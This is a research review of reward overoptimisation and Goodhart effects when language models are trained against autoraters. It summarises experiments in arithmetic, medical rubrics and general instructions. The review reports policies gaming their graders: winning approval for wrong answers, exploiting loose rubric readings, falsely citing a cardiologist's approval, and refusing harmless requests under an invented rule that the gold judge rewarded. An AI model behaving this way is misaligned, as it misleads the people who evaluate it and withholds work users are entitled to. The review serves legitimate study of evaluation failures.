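Optimising a score can lower quality when the score's error depends on something that also affects quality. In an invented example, treatment plans differ in two independent ways, the soundness of their reasoning (C) and the number of tests they order relative to the usual number (T), both measured in standard deviations. The autorater rewards both equally, so its score is S = C + T. Patients benefit from sound reasoning but are harmed by too many or too few tests, and the harm grows with the square of the departure from the usual number, so quality is Q = C − 0.4T².

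The scores have the same distribution as in the harmless case. The table gives averages for the winning output, relative to an average output of the base model.

| Outputs to choose from | Score | Quality, harmless errors | Quality, costly feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −0.06 |

With the feature that lowers quality, the quality of the highest-scoring output peaks at about 0.77 near n = 20 and then declines until that output is slightly worse than an average one, but the decline doesn't show in the score.

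An agreement study on the base model's outputs wouldn't give much warning either. On those outputs, the correlation between score and quality is 0.62 with the harmful feature and 0.71 with harmless errors. The gap is small because most of the base model's plans order close to the usual number of tests, where the autorater's mistake does little harm.

### Rare but very large errors

Quality can also fall when errors are independent of quality, if a few of them are large enough. If the autorater in the harmless case mistakenly adds 10 points to one output in 1,000, regardless of its quality, the winner's average quality is 1.08 for n = 10 and 1.61 for n = 100, but only 0.97 for n = 1,000. A sample of 1,000 contains at least one such output 63% of the time, and when it does, such an output almost always wins.

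In this example, quality would eventually recover a little, because a very large sample contains several outputs with the same 10-point error, and the better ones among them tend to win. Quality would not recover if errors had no typical size and larger samples kept turning up larger errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this case, also treating a measure as the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

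### Outputs unlike those already checked

Optimising an autorater's score could lose only a limited amount of quality if the autorater's error were limited for every policy the developer could choose, and not only for the outputs in an agreement study. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose no available policy's average score differs from its average quality by more than ε. The highest-scoring policy is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its score can be at most ε too high and the best policy's at most ε too low. With an ε of 0.2 points on a five-point scale, the loss is at most 0.4 points.

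An average error of 0.2 points on the base model's outputs gives no such guarantee, because the error may be much larger for policies that only optimisation would reach. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

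### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The clinical examples here are invented.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the harmless case above. Because the score is an imperfect measure of quality, selecting for high scores also selects for some error. For example, of several equally sound plans for a patient with asthma, one happens to use the exact wording of a guideline and scores highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theory paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this as the easiest variant to deal with. If we know how large the errors are, we can correct for them, as the formula above does when it converts a score of 3.55 into an expected quality of 1.77.

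In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range in which score and quality are correlated. Suppose the base model lists between two and six possible diagnoses, and longer lists are better because they miss fewer diseases. After training, the model lists 25. The autorater gives this list an even higher score, but the doctor can no longer tell what to test for first. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range, so extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate.

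Causal Goodhart can occur when a score rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. For example, careful doctors might usually put a follow-up date in their notes because they have thought about what could go wrong. An autorater that rewards follow-up dates would then rank the doctors' notes fairly well. But a model trained on its scores could learn to add a date to every note without considering what could go wrong.

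Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the measure itself. For example, a model falsely writes in the clinical note that a senior cardiologist has approved its plan, and the autorater raises the grade for management.

The variants can be hard to tell apart. If a model arrived at the false approval by trial and error, without representing the autorater at all, the case might be described as extremal instead. The difference matters more as models become more capable, because a model that can predict the autorater's reaction doesn't need to find such a statement by chance.

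### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring quality throughout optimisation would have required a very large number of human ratings, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

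One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it chose from 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. When it chose from 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Results for individual questions are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

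#### Measuring the distance from the base model

To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The ratio is how many times more likely each output y has become. KL is the average logarithm of that ratio over the optimised policy's outputs, and is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a model orders a scan in 10% of consultations before training and 50% afterwards, and its behaviour is otherwise the same. Then KL = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms.

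For best-of-n, KL follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues' formulas use d, the square root of KL.

#### The two curves

The gold score starts at 0 for the initial policy. In the formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes the losses that build up as the policy moves away from its starting point. The researchers estimated both constants separately for each method. Setting the derivative to zero gives the positions of the peaks.

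| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The gain falls to zero at twice the distance of the peak under best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak under reinforcement learning. The costly-feature example roughly follows the best-of-n formula, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, because its benefit grows in proportion to the score and its harm in proportion to the score squared.

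Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They say the formula for reinforcement learning probably doesn't hold near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined less under the same amount of optimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce similar effects, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used for the other. When the researchers compared the two methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

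Gao and colleagues also prove the formula for the case where the proxy's errors are independent and normal. If such errors were the only problem, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy's score did, so the gold score's decline must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart and doubt that their models could produce the adversarial variant. Their experiments did not separate the mechanisms, though, so this explanation is an interpretation.

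The gold model also makes errors. If it gives a high score to an answer people would dislike, the experiment counts that answer as good. The curves therefore leave out any gap between the gold score and what people want.

### What later work added

Some methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. This supports the shape of the curve but doesn't check it against human judgments.

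Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and also explain the square root of KL. Their model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, no policy within a KL of K can have an expected gain above σ√(2K). For best-of-100, the limit is 2.69σ, close to the 2.51σ that perfect selection achieves.

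The comparison data also limit the gain, because a policy can't exploit differences in quality that the comparisons didn't capture. With M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Moving further from the base model than the data support therefore adds no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold scores depend on the number of comparisons, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores and log M explained 99.0%, a difference that wasn't significant. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. A hundredfold increase in data, from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √log M by only about a quarter. The researchers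 selected or reweighted a fixed model's outputs and did not train a policy, so the result is still untested for reinforcement learning.

### When can a proxy not be gamed?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is rarely possible to design a score so that raising it can never lower quality. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

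The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of policies. The proxy and true rewards conflict when one policy beats another on one reward but loses to it on the other. If the rewards never conflict, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Suppose the developer runs the best policy with some probability and the worst one the rest of the time. As that probability goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily, so any other policy matches one mixture in proxy reward and one in true reward. If these are different mixtures, any mixture with a probability between theirs beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the rewards conflict. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

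Some imperfect proxies are always safe when the set of policies is finite, but restricting attention to policies with nearly the highest proxy reward gives no such guarantee. In one example of a finite set, a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never contradicts the true reward, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

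The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It shows that a conflict exists, but not that training will reach it. A pair counts as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy that optimisation would almost never reach, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a higher threshold, counting a result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, reward hacking in this sense begins at d = α/β, where the whole gain has been lost, rather than at the peak.

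### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

The usual penalty for moving away from the base model is proportional to the KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this penalty can fail completely. The answer depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

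Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can obtain an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence from that model. For example, suppose the probability that the base model's output scores above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces outputs scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases gains at least about 10 points on average, with a KL of 0.15. If it instead produces outputs scoring above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases, the gain is about the same but the KL is only 0.002. The remaining outputs hardly change, so average quality can stay the same. If quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise above the base model's in the limit as the KL approaches zero.

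Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise average quality without limit. This can fail when the error depends on quality. In their example, a proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but makes unbiased normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from this middle group. They say the average quality of the selected outputs tends to 0, but it tends to 1, the upper edge of the group, because better outputs in the group need a smaller error to reach a high score. Either way, more selection eventually stops improving quality.

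Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that scored unusually high on one of the models. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, although the search could not cover every sequence. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that the decline occurs because error and quality are dependent.

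Training may not reach a policy with high reward and no added quality, even if one exists. A bounded reward, such as a grade from 1 to 5, rules out this failure. But bounds have a drawback when the real stakes are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if it counted the same as a moderate one. ResidencyRL's cap on penalties has a similar effect, since a second serious error can add no further penalty.

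### From small reward models to prompted autoraters

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on up to 90,000 comparisons between the initial policy's outputs. A prompted autorater usually has no such training set. Without one, M in Aouad and colleagues' rule has no direct equivalent, so the developer can't use the rule to decide how far to train.

The autorater's errors also have different sources. Wang and colleagues note that when an AI judge replaces human annotators, the target becomes another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and linguistic biases. More comparisons would make Gao and colleagues' proxies more accurate, but they would not fix a rubric that omits something.

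Autoraters are also much larger than these proxies. If the trend in β continued, quality would start to fall later, but the trend comes from reward models of the same design trained on the same labels. A prompted autorater can follow instructions, so a capable policy could influence its grade by putting instructions in its answer, which may not work on a small reward model. A developer therefore can't use the formulas to predict where quality would peak with an autorater, or whether a normal training run would reach that peak.

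## What happens when models are trained hard against an autorater?

In several 2026 studies, researchers trained models against language-model autoraters and measured quality separately. The results are easiest to interpret for arithmetic, where the correct answers are known and no second judge is needed.

### Approval without accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, for up to 96 steps per round.

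On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the model approved rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed about the same.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou required an answer format that left no room for reasoning. The same model solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason. Zhou chose the restriction deliberately, because an autorater can wrongly approve an answer only if the answer is wrong:

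approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

Here FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the autorater accepts, and FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of correct answers it rejects. Approval can't go above 100%, so it can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. This is true of any autorater, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable bound.

When the model answered without reasoning, training came close to that limit, with approval ending 73.5 percentage points above accuracy out of a possible 79 or so. When the model could reason, it started at 83.6% accuracy on a variant of the test, and the gap was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where it started at 89.3%, approval was slightly below accuracy.

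*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used GRPO, the training method behind ResidencyRL, to train two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on 5,473 GSM8K problems. The autorater saw a problem and a proposed solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward rose with the autorater's probability of answering "Yes" relative to "No". Wang tested eight autoraters with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings with the two trained models. Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step and no penalty for moving away from the base model.

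The table shows results on 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps, for three autoraters from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Policy | Autorater | Approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
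| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Training against the smallest of these autoraters did serious damage. Training against the largest was harmless but produced no measurable improvement. Average accuracy was never measured at more than 4 points above its starting value in any of the 12 combinations.

Most of the wrong answers that won approval looked like ordinary solutions. In one that the 7-billion-parameter autorater accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Zhou found similar results, and the wrong answers that won approval after training were shorter on average than those that won it before, so a preference for longer answers can't explain why they were approved.

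### What a correct reward would have taught

Accuracy might have stayed flat because the training was too short to teach arithmetic under any reward, rather than because the autorater was at fault. Both studies checked this by rewarding correct answers instead of answers the autorater approved. In Zhou's control, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the autorater's approval didn't become inflated.

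In Wang's control, which used the correct reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 problems (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is compatible with no gain, so its failure to improve under the 7-billion-parameter autorater is not evidence against that autorater. Its fall to 9% under the smallest autorater does count against that autorater, because the policy ended at 32% with the correct reward.

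When the smaller policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter autorater, the accuracy of the answers it sampled during training rose from 23% to a peak of 47%, which would have looked encouraging in the training logs alone. Held-out accuracy stayed flat because Wang measured it by always taking the model's most probable next token. After 50 steps, accuracy on the held-out problems had risen by 14.7 points with random sampling but by only 2.6 points when the model always took the most probable token, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

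Training had mostly made the model give its most common answer even more often. This helps anyone who samples its answers at random, but it isn't a new ability. The same happened with the correct reward, so it isn't a sign of reward hacking either.

### Other autoraters accept the same errors

If a policy has learned only to exploit one autorater's quirks, a different autorater should reject the wrong answers that the first one accepts. Zhou had four other models grade Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after training. Of the three training runs, the table shows the one in which the errors transferred least. The figures for correct answers follow from the difference between the two acceptance rates, which Zhou reports.

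| Autorater | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 95% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |

All of them, including the two from other developers, became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B looks the most resistant when judged only on wrong answers, but it also began to reject more correct ones and ended up accepting both kinds at nearly the same rate. Shared errors of this kind could partly explain the psychiatric model's gain under GPT-5.6-Luna.

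An autorater can evidently approve a wrong answer even when it can do the arithmetic needed to reject it. Qwen3-4B can solve about 93% of the problems, yet it accepted 91% of the wrong answers it read. In a smaller test where it had to write down its own answer before judging, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers.

The outcome also varies from run to run. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and autorater, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, without a matching rise in accuracy, and approval didn't rise in the other two. A developer who saw only one of those two runs could conclude that the reward was safe.

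### The autorater's ability and its lead over the model

Wang also investigated whether an autorater's resistance to being gamed depends on how good it is or on how much better it is than the policy. If the gap is what matters, an autorater that is safe for a weak model may fail for a better one, and each new model needs a better autorater.

Wang measured an autorater's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lead over the policy is

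gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

To measure how deeply training had fooled an autorater, Wang computed

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. This is the share of the remaining room for error that training has used up. For example, the 7-billion-parameter autorater initially accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and later 47%, which gives an h of about 0.37.

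Before running the relevant stage, Wang chose two combinations for which the accounts make different predictions. The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter autorater has a gap of 2.40. The larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter autorater has a gap of 1.49, although that autorater is better in absolute terms. If the gap were decisive, h should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5 with the 3-billion-parameter autorater. Instead, it took about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger autorater, and h levelled off at 0.82 instead of 0.41.

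Across all 12 combinations, the final level of h had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). This favours absolute ability over the gap, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero, so the data don't establish which is the better predictor. All but one of the autoraters were at least as large as their policies, and the exception solved about as many problems as its policy, so the study provides little evidence about policies that are clearly more capable than their autoraters.

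AUC is also an imperfect guide to an autorater's resistance. On the smaller policy's answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B had almost the same AUC before training (0.842 and 0.844), but h levelled off at 0.67 for one and 0.82 for the other. Across three autoraters from different families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, final h ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

### Training on medical rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to write free-text answers to 12,519 medical prompts, for about 475 steps. They ran the same experiment on science questions. Each prompt had its own rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the autorater marked as met.

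The researchers compared a weak autorater, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the base model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority verdict of a panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. The researchers kept the panel out of training and used it every 25 steps to grade the model's answers to 300 test prompts per domain.

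Mahmoud and colleagues then took the criteria that the training autorater had newly marked as met since the previous check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They call this the exploitation rate. If the model newly earns credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training autorater | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
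| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of newly earned credit was for things the panel unanimously considered missing. With larger policies of 14 or 32 billion parameters, that share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave their answers higher scores overall.

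The panel is a less reliable standard for the strong autorater than for the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models' judgments with medical experts' pass-or-fail judgments on other answers, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong autorater, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, within the panel members' range of 79.7 to 80.9, while the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3. So some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong autorater's run may have been deserved.

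The autoraters erred mostly by reading criteria too loosely. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied a required statement without making it, or was on topic but lacked the specific claim. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the 53,447 cases. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

An autorater normally has many such weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to an autorater. They can then identify when the policy begins to exploit a bias and compare how easily policies discover and use different ones.

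As a check with other prompts and rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had fallen to 0.277 by step 450. The drop erased a quarter of its gain, which implies that the base model scored about 0.23, so the trained model was still better on this benchmark. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

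The decline did not show in the weak autorater's own scores, which were highest at or near the end of training, long after the HealthBench score had peaked.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A strong autorater can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the base model with the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged the same kind of answers without rubrics.

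The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Change from base to trained model |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that require the grader to check whether a claim is true or whether something undesirable is absent. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down slightly from 51.6%. Its answers were also 2.8 times as long.

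The judgments without rubrics aren't neutral either. Under their prompt, a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The factual rating also depends on the number of errors, with one or two minor ones earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. At the same rate of errors per sentence, an answer 2.8 times as long would contain 2.8 times as many errors and get a lower rating. The fall in factual correctness therefore doesn't show that individual statements became less reliable, though a patient who reads the longer answer still encounters more false ones.

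No clinicians compared the two models, so we don't know which set of judgments is closer to expert opinion. HealthBench scores can't resolve this, because 76% of the rubric weight is also for including something in the answer. Longer, more complete answers may explain both the model's gain on HealthBench and its lower rating without a rubric.

ResidencyRL had a better result on a more trusted measure, the preferences of blinded physicians. Its reward included penalties for serious errors and long conversations, which Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics mostly lacked. These penalties may have helped, but the two studies also differ in the model, the task, the autorater and the amount of training.

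### When the gold autorater is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale designed an experiment much like Gao and colleagues', but with language-model autoraters and much longer training. They treated as the gold standard the scores of gpt-oss-120b, which rated answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these judgments, then used them as autoraters to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

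Some of the autoraters gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Before using the autoraters in training, Liu and colleagues measured their agreement with the gold standard on ordinary outputs. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Training autorater | Agreement with gold standard | What happened to the gold score |
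|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose at first, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold model | 89.7 | fell in much the same way |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 85.1 | never became high |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on the gold model's reasoning and scores | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on the gold model's reasoning and scores | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

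Agreement with the gold standard did not predict these outcomes. The Qwen3-14B autorater with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet policies learned to exploit it. The two versions of Qwen3-4B differed in agreement by less than a point but led to opposite outcomes.

Among autoraters that didn't reason, larger ones allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but none prevented it. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the base model didn't prevent it at any of four strengths either. Reasoning helped more when it was longer. Policies declined more severely when trained against an autorater that used about 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict than against one that used about 200, and the best results came with nearly 1,000.

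Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning autorater and found that the policy had stopped doing the tasks, even though its gold scores had risen. It refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule that forbade them, and added text praising the refusal. In one case, it refused to write a short essay on habits for success, and the gold model treated the invented rule as valid and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy.

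The gold model already had instructions to look for outputs written to manipulate the score, and more specific warnings didn't help. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second policy, trained against an autorater that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult technical prompts.

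The gold autorater gave the refusing policy an excellent score, which undermines the use of one autorater as the gold standard for another. A gold autorater can reveal only errors it doesn't share with the training autorater. Here, the training autorater had learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning, so it probably acquired some of the same weaknesses. Closer imitation then reduced the measured gap between them without making either one accurate.

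Disagreement between two autoraters is more informative than agreement. If the gold autorater's score falls while the training autorater's score rises, at least one of them is wrong, and the training autorater is more likely to be. If both scores rise, the outputs may have improved, or both autoraters may have given high scores to the same exploit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only reading the outputs could distinguish these two explanations.

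The policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had discovered the strategy by then. The number of samples may help explain how a small model found it. With a batch size of 1,024, 1,200 steps produce at least 1.2 million outputs. An output with a one-in-a-million chance on each sample would have about a 70% chance of appearing at least once, and a high reward would then make similar outputs more likely. A shorter experiment could have ended with a rising gold score and no sign of a problem.

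The policies trained from the two Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, which limits how far this generalises. The judges that failed also date from 2025. Newer ones may detect this particular strategy, though others might still work.

### Selection and prompts

A developer can also optimise against an autorater without changing the model's weights, by selecting among outputs or rewriting the prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these two methods with training, using mathematical analysis and a numerical illustration but no new experiments on language models.

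Best-of-n selection can return only what the unchanged model writes, so it is unlikely to find a very rare exploit. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never appear among 16 candidates. But selection can greatly widen the gap between approval and correctness when errors are common. In another of Zhou's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. With one candidate per problem, approval exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. When the model used its own verdicts to choose among 16, the excess rose to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Using Qwen3-8B as the judge reduced the excess to 38 points.

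Prompt optimisation has a different risk, which is that a one-line instruction may alter every later output, even though people can read the prompt and see what changed. Wahi points out that limiting the number of edits doesn't limit the change in behaviour, whereas a penalty on KL divergence limits it directly.

In Wahi's main example of prompt optimisation, a language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt of a document-reviewing system to raise the autorater's score. One revision added an instruction to use the autorater's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the autorater accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

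The size of that jump is uncertain. Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), describes ten sets of 9 to 100 test cases each. In that range, only a set of 65 cases could give both 23.1% and 80.0%, and none of the ten is that size. At least one of the percentages therefore probably comes from part of a set, and the 80.0% may not apply to every case in the set.

The field report also describes an optimiser meant to bring an autorater's scores closer to reference ratings of software quality. The optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The autorater then returned text without ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every rating. On average, a 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the autorater's original 4s and 5s had been, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder rubric.

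So agreement with experts can itself become a target and lose its meaning. Mean error doesn't measure whether ratings distinguish good software from bad, which a constant rating of 3 can't do. A rank correlation would have exposed the problem, because constant ratings can't rank anything.

These incidents show that such failures occur in working systems, but not how often. The test sets were small, the pass rates came from single runs, and in the software set only 15 of the 54 reference ratings came directly from people.

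### When quality rose, stalled or fell

The effect of a stronger autorater depends on what the researchers measured.

| Experiment and measure | Weaker autorater | Stronger autorater |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, accuracy of the smaller policy | fell by 24 points | unchanged |
| Zhou, pass rate of selected programs | almost unchanged | not reported for the larger judge |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, HealthBench | rose, then lost a quarter of the gain | rose and roughly held |
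| Mahmoud and colleagues, overall medical quality without a rubric | fell by about 2.3 points out of 7 | fell by about 1 point |
| Liu and colleagues, gold score without reasoning | lower peak, earlier decline | higher peak, later decline |

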